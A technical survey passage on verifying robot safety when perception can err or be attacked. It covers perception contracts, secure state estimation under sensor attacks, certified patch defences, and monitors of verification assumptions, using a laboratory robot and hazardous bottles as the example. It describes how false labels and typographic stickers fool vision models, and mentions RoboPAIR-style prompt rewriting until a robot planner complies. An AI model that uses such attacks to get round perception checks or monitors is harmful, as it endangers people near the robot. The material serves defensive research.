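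After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of environments and a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled reports. The aircraft landed safely in all 30 random simulations within this set, but left the boxes in 8 of 10 simulations in environments that the algorithm had removed. Some of the removed conditions were hard to foresee. Perception failed in almost ideal ambient light when the sun was at a certain angle, because the glare hid the runway points. In dimmer light, the same sun angle helped perception. With starting heights of 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, the algorithm found conditions in which all 30 simulated landings failed.

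The proposition requires every report to lie within the contract, but about one sampled report in 13 did not. The proof therefore applies to an aircraft with better perception than the one tested. One of the 30 safe runs left the range predicted in the proof. The 30 safe runs are separate evidence, and on their own they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. For a racing drone in the same paper, the target was for only 70% of reports to lie within the contract. All 20 simulated flights in the drone's allowed environments were safe, but a bound that nearly three reports in ten may break contributes little to that conclusion.

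### A contract for labels

The idea applies to labels as well as distances. For the laboratory robot, the state is the true labelling of the room, the report is the perceived labelling on the map, and the contract specifies which differences between them are acceptable. The distances in this example are illustrative.

| Proposition | The contract | Where it applies | Value on the map elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
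| `flammable(c)` | Perception never misses it | Container within 1 metre, label facing the camera, lights on | True |
| `closed(a)` | Perception never misses it | Entrance within 3 metres and in view, lights on | True |
| `at(dock)` | Perception never invents it | Everywhere | Not needed |

The contract allows false positives because, by the one-sided error result, they cannot make Rule A, B or C hold on the map while it fails in the room. The result covers all three rules only if the robot also never misses `on_plate(c)`, `at(a)` or `alarm`. Detecting these depends on the gripper, the position sensor and the connection to the alarm, and each needs its own contract.

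The last column is necessary because the rules apply everywhere and the camera contract does not. The map lists a bottle as flammable until the robot has read its label from close up, which is safe but restrictive. An area the robot cannot see counts as closed, so if the alarm sounds while the robot is deep inside the store, it has no acceptable plan for reaching the dock until it can see the corridor. A wired door sensor would solve this problem but would need its own contract.

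In this contract, `flammable(c)` has to describe the contents of the bottle, not its label, which makes testing harder. Test sets are usually annotated by people who look at photographs and write down what they see. If a bottle of acetone were labelled "water", they would write "water" too, and the test would record no miss. Somebody has to know from another source what the bottles contain.

A checker needs to know how likely a bottle is to be flammable when the map lists it as harmless, and an inverse contract for labels gives this estimate. That probability depends on the mix of bottles as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector misses 5% of flammable bottles and never raises a false alarm. In a store with 20 flammable bottles and 80 harmless ones, it will list about 81 as harmless, and about one of those, or 1.2%, will be flammable. In a store with 80 flammable bottles and 20 harmless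 ones, the same detector will list about 24 as harmless, and about four of those, or 17%, will be flammable. An inverse contract measured in one laboratory can therefore be wrong in another, or in the same laboratory after a delivery of solvents.

### Error rates in place of absolute bounds

Real detectors sometimes miss things, so a contract that assumes they never do is usually false. Several groups instead estimate how often perception errs and calculate from that how likely the whole system is to break a rule.

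The estimate can be wrong because it comes from a limited number of tests. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this for a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into short stretches and calculate, for each stretch, a range that probably contains the true detection rate. The range is wide where data are scarce. They widen it further to account for how much the rate changes within the stretch, which they estimate from a curve fitted to all the data. A program then finds the lowest and highest chances of avoiding a collision across all detection rates within these ranges.

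The result holds only if every range is right, so each range needs a higher confidence level than the result does. For 95% confidence over 40 stretches, each range needs 99.875% confidence, because the 40 error chances of 0.125% could add up to 5%.

Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detections during 500 approaches in a driving simulator, then let the car brake by itself in another 500 runs that began 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs. The range they calculated contained the measured safety rate whatever the length of the stretches. An older method that used single estimates instead of ranges never did. The result supports their method, but the number of detections overstates the evidence. Each approach contributed on average about nine consecutive images to each five-metre stretch, and these images are not independent tests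 because they show the same red car from almost the same place.

A single error rate also hides differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centreline of a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate error model for each lighting condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline in two stretches of 20 steps each, starting from a nearly ideal position.

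| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step, in the proportions of the data | 30.7% |

Pooling all the images would give the last figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

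Watson and colleagues also bound the risk of failure over a long journey. If the chance of failure in any one stretch is at most ε, whatever situation the previous stretch left the aircraft in, then the chance of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, regardless of the order in which conditions occur. With ε at 1% and 50 stretches, the bound is 39.5%, so a small risk per task can become large over a week of work.

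*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about the data from uncertainty about each run. Its nested guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, at least a share 1 − β of runs satisfies the rule. The two numbers should not be merged, because they measure different risks. At 95% confidence, a guarantee that 99% of runs are safe allows one unsafe run in a hundred even if the data are good, and leaves a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the 99% is wrong.

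They also ask whether a guarantee from one environment still applies in another. They collect new data there and calculate how likely the old error ranges are to still fit. In a simulated navigation task, this confidence was between 65% and 78% for four sets of data from the original environment, and zero for ten environments with a large systematic error in the position estimates. They left out smaller errors because they were not sure whether the guarantee still applied in those cases. The method therefore detected large changes, but its behaviour with small ones is unknown.

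### Three looks at one label

Repeated observation seems to be a cheap way to lower an error rate. Suppose the detector misses a flammable bottle 5% of the time, and the robot photographs each bottle three times and treats it as flammable if any photograph shows a hazard. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, which is one flammable bottle in 8,000.

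The calculation is wrong if the label causes the miss. All three photographs show the same faded, torn or false label, so if the robot misses the bottle in one, it misses it in all three. The chance of missing it all three times is therefore still 5%, which is 400 times the calculated figure.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that 1% of flammable bottles have a label that defeats the detector every time, and that random errors, such as those from glare or blur, account for the rest of the 5%. The chance of three misses is then just over 1%. Even with a hundred photographs, the chance of missing the bottle every time would not fall below 1%, because extra photographs only help with the random errors. The 5% figure alone does not show which case applies. An engineer has to photograph the same bottles repeatedly and count how often a bottle missed once is missed again.

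The probabilistic models have the same weakness. Peper and colleagues use a model in which the environment is a new random draw at every step. The braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues likewise treats each detection as a new draw, with a probability that depends on the distance. These are reasonable descriptions of sensor noise, but they don't fit a label on a bottle or a sign on a door, which stays the same at every step.

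### What changes when somebody chooses the scene

The 5% miss rate is an average over the bottles in a test set, so it doesn't apply to a bottle that an attacker has relabelled, which the robot misses every time. Adding that bottle to a test set of 10,000 would raise the rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. To cause harm, the attacker needs only that bottle and a request to heat it.

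An average error rate is useful when the robot's errors are unrelated to the moments at which they do harm. Labels fade on bottles the robot is never asked to heat as well as on those it is. An attacker can deliberately cause errors at the harmful moments, and can also look for the conditions in which perception is already worst. On the taxiway, anyone able to turn off the lights could raise the risk from 3% to 55%. The rule for long journeys offers some protection because it holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, including one an attacker picks, but it covers only the conditions that the engineers measured.

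Validation in the new environment has a related gap. Peper and colleagues summarize how well the old error ranges fit by taking the median over all the system's states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Tampering with one bottle spoils the fit in only one state, so the median does not change. They also prove a guarantee for their most conservative version, which uses the worst state instead, but they consider that figure a poor indicator in practice because it is sensitive to missing data.

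A perception contract with strict conformance has no averages for an attacker to exploit, but it covers only the allowed environments. The landing study described each environment by two numbers, one for light and one for sun angle, which cannot represent a false line painted across the runway. The proposition remains true, but it does not apply to landings on that runway. Li and colleagues note a similar limit in their own approach, which assumes that conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

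### Adding altered scenes to the allowed set

Engineers can add scenes with stickers, forged signs and relabelled bottles to the allowed set, test perception on them, and prove safety for the larger set. For many alterations this is the right approach. If a robot still recognizes a bottle of acetone with a joke sticker or a handwritten label, its contract covers more of what happens in a laboratory.

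The number of samples needed depends on the kind of claim. The formula for n does not depend on the size of the allowed set, so 34,500 samples are enough for an average over any collection of scenes. But an attacker can exploit an average. To make the claim separately for each kind of altered label, engineers have to sample each kind. With 2,000 combinations of wording, typeface and placement, and the same overall confidence as in the landing study, each combination needs about 72,500 photographs, or 145 million in total. A looser test, in which 299 photographs without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, needs about 600,000 photographs to cover all the combinations.

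Even then, the tests cover only the combinations on the list. For distances, the engineers can fill the gaps between measurements, because a detector that works at 20 metres and at 22 probably works at 21. Cleaveland and colleagues rely on this when they widen their ranges with a smooth curve. Text lacks this smoothness. Adding "non" to "flammable" reverses its meaning, so tests on one wording may give no information about a similar one.

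A contract can restrict the robot's behaviour even further. A bottle of water labelled "water" and a bottle of acetone with the same shape and label produce identical camera images, so the perception software returns the same report for both. If a robot that relies on its camera heats the water, it also heats the acetone. A contract that covers both cases can guarantee Rule A only if the robot refuses to heat water in a correctly labelled bottle.

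The landing algorithm avoids this kind of deadlock by removing difficult environments until the proof succeeds. This works for glare because an airport can measure the light and send the aircraft elsewhere, but a laboratory cannot exclude false labels by looking at them.

The robot can escape the dilemma if it has evidence from outside the image. If it also weighs the bottle and can estimate the volume, the two scenes produce different reports, and a contract can allow heating in one and forbid it in the other. Without such evidence, the allowed set must exclude acetone in bottles labelled "water". The guarantee then depends on who can refill or relabel a bottle, and testing the camera cannot establish that.

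## Assumptions that bound what an attacker can do

An attacker model defines what an attacker can access, know and change. Control theorists, who study how to steer physical systems using sensor readings, use these models to prove that a system will obey temporal-logic rules despite an attack. They specify what the attacker can corrupt, then look for a controller that makes the system obey the rules under every attack the model allows, however clever. The proof relies on real attackers staying within the model's limits, but not on average error rates, which an attacker can exploit.

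### A list of possible attacks

Niu, Li and Clark (2022), in *Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints*, prove a result for robots whose position sensors may be under attack, assuming limits on the attacker. Engineers list a finite number of fault patterns, each a set of sensors the attacker might control. The attacker picks one pattern, unknown to the robot, and can make those sensors report anything, but cannot switch to other sensors once the attack has begun.

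The robot runs one estimator for each pattern, using only the sensors outside that pattern. Each estimator is an extended Kalman filter, a standard way of combining a model of the robot's motion with noisy readings. Whichever pattern the attacker chose, one estimator therefore uses only uncompromised sensors, but which one is unknown.

At each moment, the controller looks for a motor command that is acceptable according to all the estimates. If there is one, it doesn't matter which estimate is right. If there is none, some of the estimates conflict, and the robot has to reject some of them:

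1. Find two estimators, i and k, whose estimates are more than a distance θ apart.
2. Compute a baseline estimate that ignores the sensors in both patterns.
3. Reject whichever of the two is more than θ/2 from the baseline.

Suppose the attacker chose pattern i. Estimator i and the baseline then both use only uncompromised sensors. Niu and colleagues assume that two such estimates differ by at most θ/2, so the robot keeps estimate i. Estimate k is more than θ from estimate i, so it must be more than θ/2 from the baseline, and the robot rejects it.

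The controller keeps the estimated position farther from the edge of a forbidden region than the largest assumed estimation error. If all errors stay within their assumed bounds, the robot satisfies its rule with probability 1. If the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot satisfies the rule with at least that probability.

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with one simulation of two wheeled robots that had to visit destinations in order and avoid a forbidden region. Each robot had seven sensors, including two for its position along each axis, and the attacker falsified one of each pair. Both robots completed the task. When a controller that trusted all the sensors was used instead, the robots entered the forbidden region and one never reached its first destination.

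If the list had included an attack on each sensor of a pair as a separate pattern, the baseline would have had to ignore both sensors. The remaining sensors measure speed and orientation, which don't reveal where the robot started. The engineers would therefore need to know in advance which sensor of each pair an attacker could reach.

### How many sensors recovery takes

Often engineers can't list the patterns and assume only that at most s sensors are corrupt. Secure state estimation means working out a system's true state despite false readings. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the state can be recovered exactly in the absence of noise if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

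The factor of 2 is needed because an attacker who controls s sensors can hide a difference between two states that appears on 2s sensors. Suppose states X and Y would produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors. If the true state is X, the attacker makes s of those 2s sensors read as they would in Y. If the true state is Y, the attacker makes the other s read as they would in X. The readings are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the two states apart.

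Suppose the laboratory robot stands still in the corridor, 6 metres from its dock, and every sensor measures the distance to the dock directly. The attacker wants the map to show the robot as docked, at distance 0.

| Sensors | Corrupt at most | Readings in metres | Positions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0, 6 | 0 or 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 6, 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 0 or 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

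In the second row, a true distance of 0 would require two corrupt sensors, which the assumption excludes. At least 2s + 1 sensors of this kind are needed. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) states that, in general, recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupt.

Having enough sensors isn't sufficient. If the third sensor measures wheel speed, the readings 0 metres, 6 metres and "not moving" still fit both positions, because removing the two distance sensors leaves nothing that locates the robot. For the same reason, Niu and colleagues' robots fail the condition for one arbitrary corrupt sensor, despite having seven sensors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to attackers who also control some of the motors.

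The laboratory rules need less than exact recovery, because each tolerates one kind of error. Rule A only requires that perception never misses `flammable(c)`. Suppose at most s sensors are corrupt, and s + 1 sensors each detect flammable contents reliably when uncorrupted. If the map lists a container as flammable whenever any of these sensors detects it, the map never misses a hazard, because at least one of them is uncorrupted. Rule C requires that perception never reports `at(dock)` when it is false, so the map records the robot as docked only if all s + 1 sensors agree that it is. Two sensors are therefore enough when one is corrupt. In the first row of the table, the map would not record the robot as docked, and the robot would keep driving.

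With two sensors instead of three, an attacker who controls one can fake a hazard and stop the robot from heating anything. If Rule B also covers the dock, perception must avoid both kinds of error in `at(dock)`, and the robot needs three sensors again.

### A game in which each player sees part of the state

Some control theorists assume the attacker can act throughout the run. In *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019), the attacker knows the controller's policy, observes the full state and tampers with the commands to the motors. The controller chooses the policy with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying an LTL formula.

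Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, hide part of the state from both sides. At each step, the robot and the attacker each receive an observation that depends on the true state through a fixed table of probabilities, one table per player. They then act at the same time, and the two actions together determine the chance of each next state. Each player chooses actions with a controller that has a limited number of memory states. The aim is

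max over robot controllers, min over attacker controllers, of P(the run satisfies φ)

The labels in this model come from the true state, so P is the probability that the robot actually satisfies the specification, which is required for a real-world guarantee.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues use an example grid of six cells with one goal and one unsafe cell. The robot observes its state correctly 80% of the time, and the attacker observes it correctly 60% of the time. An attack lowers the chance that a move goes as intended from 80% to 60%. The method assumes that the robot's designers know how much memory the attacker's controller has. The search algorithm can also report that no solution exists when there is one, as the authors show with this grid.

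The attacker can push the robot off course but can't change what it observes, since the observation table is fixed. An engineer could represent false labels by making the text on each bottle part of the state and letting the attacker rewrite it.

The result would be correct but not very useful. Suppose a robot must heat some water without ever heating acetone. One bottle holds water and another holds acetone, but both are labeled "water", and the attacker decides which goes on the left. A robot that always takes the left bottle always fails, because the attacker puts the acetone there. A robot that chooses at random succeeds half the time, and no strategy can guarantee a higher success rate, because the two bottles produce identical observations.

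### One sign misleads every camera

The redundancy condition counts corrupt sensors, which makes sense when an attacker has to break into each one separately. But a "water" label on a bottle of acetone misleads every camera that reads it, without any break-in. On a robot with three cameras, the number of corrupt sensors, s, is then 3 out of 3. Adding a fourth camera and borrowing a fifth from another robot raises s to 5 out of 5.

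Using different vision models on the same image helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *InfraPatch* (2026) summarizes research in which images optimized to fool CLIP-like models also fooled larger models that generate text. It also describes how retraining one CLIP encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, made the larger models that reuse it more robust. Agreement between two models with the same encoder is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Typographic attacks, which use printed words, also work across encoders. Iranmanesh and Liu point out that SigLIP, which newer robot models such as OpenVLA use in place of CLIP, is still vulnerable to them.

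Even models with no weakness in common would agree on a well-made false label, because "water" is what it says.

A depth camera or laser scanner doesn't read text, so it really is independent of the label. It can confirm that there is a bottle on the bench, and where, but not that the contents are flammable. In the language of the redundancy condition, removing the cameras leaves `flammable(c)` unobservable, however many lasers the robot has. The propositions in the three rules differ widely in this respect:

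| Rule | Proposition | Evidence that scene text can't change | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `on_plate(c)` | Depth camera, or a scale under the hot plate | Little |
| A | `flammable(c)` | Weight and volume, or a vapour sensor | Any liquid these sensors can't tell from water |
| B | `at(a)` | Laser position on a stored floor plan | Room names, if the robot reads them from door signs |
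| B | `closed(a)` | A wired contact on the door | Closures that exist only as a notice |
| C | `alarm` | A wired link to the alarm panel | Little |
| C | `at(dock)` | Charging current | Little |

Independent sensors could protect Rule C almost completely against false text. They could protect Rule B where an area is closed by a locked door, but not where it is closed only by a sheet of paper saying that the floor is contaminated. For Rule A, they can detect that something is on the plate, but identifying the contents is harder and needs a separate sensor. A scale isn't always enough, because it could distinguish acetone from water by density but not anisole, a flammable solvent with almost exactly the same density as water.

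Engineers can still use the redundancy condition if they count sources of evidence instead of sensors. For a bottle, the sources might be its printed label, the database entry for its tracking number and its place in the store. A sticker over the label of a flammable bottle falsifies one of the three, but the robot still refuses to heat the bottle if its map lists a bottle as flammable whenever any source indicates that it is. A student who refills a water bottle with acetone and puts it back on the water shelf, however, makes all three wrong in one step. So s has to be the largest number of sources that a single action can falsify, which for refilling is all three.

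### Proofs that a small sticker can't change the answer

The attacker model could instead limit how much of an image the attacker can alter. Researchers who study image classifiers call the altered region an adversarial patch. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer on a given image, whatever is printed on the patch. This is a large advantage over testing when the patch contains text, because nobody has to try every wording and typeface.

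PatchCleanser, a widely used certified defence from 2022, works by covering parts of the image. It uses a set of square masks, chosen so that any patch of the stated size fits entirely under at least one mask. The defence runs in two rounds:

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, return it. If no such mask passes, return the majority answer.

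An image is certified if the classifier gives the right answer for the clean version under every pair of masks. Suppose someone then adds a patch. The classifier still gives the right answer under the mask that hides the patch, so if all the first-round answers agree, they are right. In the second round, a wrong answer can't hold under every added mask, because one of them hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the answer under the mask that hides the patch is in the minority, and it stays right under every added mask.

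*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly on ImageNet, a 1,000-class photograph collection, and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Traffic signs are harder because a mask can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence certified only 4.8% of German traffic-sign images with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. With a smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

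They then trained the ResNet-50 on images with pairs of the defence's own masks applied, half the time choosing a mask near the centre. The certified share rose to 60.0% for a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Under actual attacks, the defence gave the right answer 85.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% with ordinary training. Those attacks were digital and aimed at the undefended classifier, so an attacker who targets the defence might do better. The certified figure doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every patch of that size.

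Certified accuracy is still a share of test images. Checking a certificate requires the clean image and its correct label, and a robot in operation has neither. It can't tell whether the sign in front of it belongs to the certified 60% or the other 40%, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can look for signs in the 40%.

The size limit is a bigger problem for scene text, because an attacker can print a larger sticker. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation, the robot usually picked up the sticker itself, so the text could fill most of the image that the classifier received. *CertMask* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy than earlier defences with less computation, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

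Masking also works only if the rest of the image shows the truth. A cup with "knife" written on it still looks like a cup when a mask hides the word. But when a mask hides the false label on a bottle of acetone, only a clear liquid is visible, so certification would require the classifier to recognize acetone without reading anything. A genuine "closed" sign hung at the entrance to an open corridor contains no patch, and if the classifier reads it correctly, the corridor is wrongly marked as closed on the map.

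*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extends certified defences to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. This suits a semantic map, which stores several properties for each object, and the bound is tighter if the attacker has only one patch. But the method keeps the same assumptions about patch size and what remains visible.

### Encoders that pay less attention to words

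Other defences change how the model handles text. They assume no limit on the size of the sticker, but they come with no proof that they work. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) leave CLIP unchanged and learn one artificial word to put before each class name, so the model compares a photograph with, for example, "a photo of a [learned word] dog". They trained the word so that images with false text match the right class and ordinary images match as before.

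Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, changed the encoder instead. They found that text in an image influences CLIP's summary of it through a small number of attention heads in the second half of the network. Attention heads are components that pass information between parts of the image. They ranked the heads by how strongly they focus on regions with text, then switched them off one at a time, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. This removed at most 10.1% of the heads.

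The two defences can be compared on photographs of real objects with false labels attached. The figures are the percentages that one version of CLIP classified correctly.

| Set of photographs | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |

Both methods helped on all three sets, but neither was better than the other on every set. Dyslexify still left 29% of the RTA-100 photographs misclassified, though some of those errors would probably occur without any text. These are average rates on sets of about 100 to 1,000 photographs, so they don't bound what an attacker can do.

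Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence. They consider such tests infeasible because the usual method adjusts an image in small steps, and text can't change that way. But an attacker can instead print fifty labels, photograph them and keep the one that works, much as RoboPAIR rewrites a prompt until the planner complies.

Their defence also protects only the summary. Models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images, use the separate numbers for each part of the image as well, and text can still affect the answer through those numbers. The defence might therefore help a robot that identifies objects with CLIP, but it might not help one that asks a vision-language model what is in a bottle.

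Hufe and colleagues recommend their models where the danger of manipulated text outweighs the usefulness of reading. A laboratory robot needs protection from manipulated text but also has to read labels. A designer could use the modified encoder to identify objects and a separate text reader for hazard labels. The robot would then more often recognize a cup with "knife" written on it as a cup, but a false "water" label would mislead it as easily as before.

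### Control over who can write a label

The remaining way to limit false text is to restrict who can put it there. The attacker in Iranmanesh and Liu's study needs no access to the robot's software, only a printed sticker, a few moments in the building and a rough idea of what the robot usually fetches, so most visitors could carry out the attack. Keeping strangers out of the building reduces the number of possible attackers, but everyone who works there could still do it.

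A laboratory can make forgery harder by printing each label with a digital signature, a code that only the bottle store can produce and the robot can verify. The robot would then ignore any label without a valid code. But anyone with a photocopier can duplicate a valid label and stick the copy on another bottle. A chip that answers the robot's challenge with a secret key is much harder to copy, though a person can still move it to another bottle unless removal destroys the chip.

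Neither protects against refilling, because the signed label stays on the bottle when the contents change. A seal over the cap can prevent this problem if the robot or a person checks it before heating. Rule A then depends on the assumption that the store filled the bottle with what the label says and nobody has opened it since. This assumption has to cover honest staff as well as attackers, since the student who refilled the water bottle meant no harm. It also excludes bottles that somebody has legitimately opened, which are common in a working laboratory.

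## Checking the perception assumption while the robot runs

A seal over a bottle's cap supports the guarantee only if something checks the seal before the robot heats the bottle. An assumption monitor does this kind of check, testing during operation whether an assumption behind a proof still holds. The rule checker uses the map to check a plan against Rule A, while the monitor tests whether the map is reliable enough for the checker's approval to apply in the room.

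A plan can satisfy the safety rule on the robot's map when the perception assumption fails, or break the rule when the assumption holds. Suppose the map lists a bottle as water, but the bottle's seal is broken. A plan to heat it satisfies Rule A on the map, but the proof no longer shows that the plan satisfies the rule in the actual room. If the map lists acetone and the seal is intact, the proof applies and the plan breaks the rule. The robot should go ahead only when the plan satisfies the rule on the map and the perception assumption holds.

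Some monitors look for errors in perception's own output. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) connected one such monitor, *PerceMon*, to a driving simulator. It checks the output of object detectors and trackers against temporal-logic specifications. In the laboratory, such a specification might require that the detected contents of a bottle standing on a shelf never change between two images. This would catch a flickering detector but miss a false label that stays in place, because the output would be consistent.

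### Repairing an assumption that the world has broken

Some robot controllers come with their assumptions written as formulas. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) uses specifications of the form φ_e → φ_s, where φ_e describes how the surroundings may behave and φ_s what the robot must achieve. A program builds a controller that satisfies this implication, so if the surroundings violate φ_e, the controller no longer has to achieve φ_s.

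Their method works as follows:

1. Build a monitor from the parts of φ_e that must always hold.
2. Whenever a skill ends or the surroundings change, give the monitor the previous state, the skill and the new state, and test all three against each assumption.
3. If an assumption fails, relax it to allow what has just happened.
4. If no controller can now complete the task, search for a new skill that would make it possible, and build a new controller. If there is no such skill, report failure.

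In Meng and Kress-Gazit's example, a robot has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle, and the designer assumes that an obstacle in the parallel walkway will not move. The obstacle moves into the aisle before the robot has left. The method drops the assumption and adds a skill for driving through the walkway, which the robot uses to reach the loading area. They also demonstrated the framework on a real wheeled robot in a factory-like setting.

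Relaxing the violated assumption is a good response when the world has changed, but it can be wrong when perception is at fault. The monitor reads the same state as the controller, and the method takes that state to be true, so acetone in a bottle labelled "water" from the start violates no assumption. If someone later puts a "water" label on a bottle that the map already lists as acetone, the monitor can detect the change by checking an assumption that contents never change. But relaxing that assumption would make the robot accept that the bottle now contains water. After this kind of violation, the robot should keep the old entry and distrust the new reading until it has other evidence.

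### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Often a monitor can't give a definite answer, only a probability. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such probabilities in three steps:

1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, joined by "and" and "or" into a formula that is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that the assumption holds in about 90% of the cases to which the monitor gives 90%.
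3. Combine the numbers according to the formula. For two assumptions joined by "and", the simplest choice is to multiply them.

They tested this on two simulated systems, an underpowered car that has to climb a hill within 110 steps and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In each system, one monitor estimated whether the state was in the range covered by the proof, and another estimated whether the system was moving as the model predicted. The underwater vehicle had a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which broke the second assumption. The table shows how well each number predicted safety, measured as the chance that a case with a safe outcome scored higher than one with an unsafe outcome. Guessing would give 0.5.

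| Score | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State within the proven range | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion matches the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product of the two monitors' scores did better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The assumptions were worth monitoring, because when they failed, the car was safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%. More cautious calibration did not make the car's combined score more cautious, because the errors were in scores above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors to give early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

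Multiplication treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues say this is conservative unless the assumptions fail from a shared cause, but for assumptions joined by "and", a shared cause seems to make it conservative. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time, the product is 81%. If they always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, so the product is too low, which is safe. The estimate can be too high for assumptions joined by "or", such as "at least one of the two cameras reads the label correctly". If each camera is right 90% of the time, assuming independence gives 99%, but if the same false labels always mislead both cameras, the true figure is 90%.

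Calibration is also an average over cases, so an attacker can exploit it in the same way as an average error rate.

### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A robot that is unsure of the state can also act as if the worst possibility were true. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, do this for a car that follows another car by camera. They start from a perception contract C and invert it. For a report y, the possible states are

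C⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in C(x)}

They then rank states by risk, for example by how close the car is to the vehicle in front. The ranking must ensure that an action that keeps the car safe in one state also keeps it safe in every less risky state. The controller receives the riskiest state in C⁻¹(y) for which a safe action exists.

The safety proof assumes that perception conforms to the contract, which means the true state is in C⁻¹(y). The controller's action is safe in the chosen state, and the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one, so the action is also safe in the true state.

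Miao and colleagues ran 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With ordinary perception, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios and in none of the others. With the correction, it stayed safe in 33 of those 45 (73%) and took 2.8% longer to finish on average. They traced the other 12 failures to moments when the true state was outside the calculated set. They had estimated that set with a neural network trained on about 5,000 examples, and the estimated set contained the true state in 91.2% of new cases. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the set contains the true state, but nothing on board detected when that assumption was false.

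False labels create the same dilemma for this method as for any contract based on camera images. If the engineers' data included relabelled bottles, the riskiest possible contents of a bottle labelled "water" are acetone, so the robot refuses every bottle it can identify only by its label.

The ranking also fails when the riskier state for one rule is the safer state for another. This happens with Rules B and C when the alarm is sounding and the robot can't tell whether the corridor is open or closed.

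### Rules with an unknown label

The checker described so far has only two values for each proposition, and anything missing from the map counts as false. A third value, unknown, lets the map record that the robot has no good evidence either way. To evaluate a rule, the checker orders the values false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lowest value of its parts, "or" takes the highest, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. `G` takes the lowest value over all remaining moments, and `F` takes the highest.

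Here is Rule A for the plan to heat bottle 1, if the robot doesn't know what is in it:

| Step | `on_plate(bottle 1)` | `flammable(bottle 1)` | `¬on_plate ∨ ¬flammable` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | false | unknown | true |
| 4 | true | unknown | unknown |

The verdict on the plan is the lowest value in the last column, which is unknown. If the robot only carries the bottle to the bench, `on_plate` stays false, every row is true, and the checker can accept the plan even though no one has found out what the bottle contains. The three-valued check therefore prevents the robot from heating bottles with unknown contents but still lets it handle them.

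When a rule is in negation normal form, its verdict is found by taking the highest or lowest of several values, and this gives "true" in exactly the same cases if every "unknown" is first replaced by "false". The verdict is therefore "true" exactly when the rule would hold with every doubtful `p` and every doubtful `¬p` counted as false. For Rule A, that means treating the bottle as flammable. If the definite labels satisfy the conditions of the one-sided error result, a "true" verdict means the rule holds in the room whatever the doubtful labels turn out to be.

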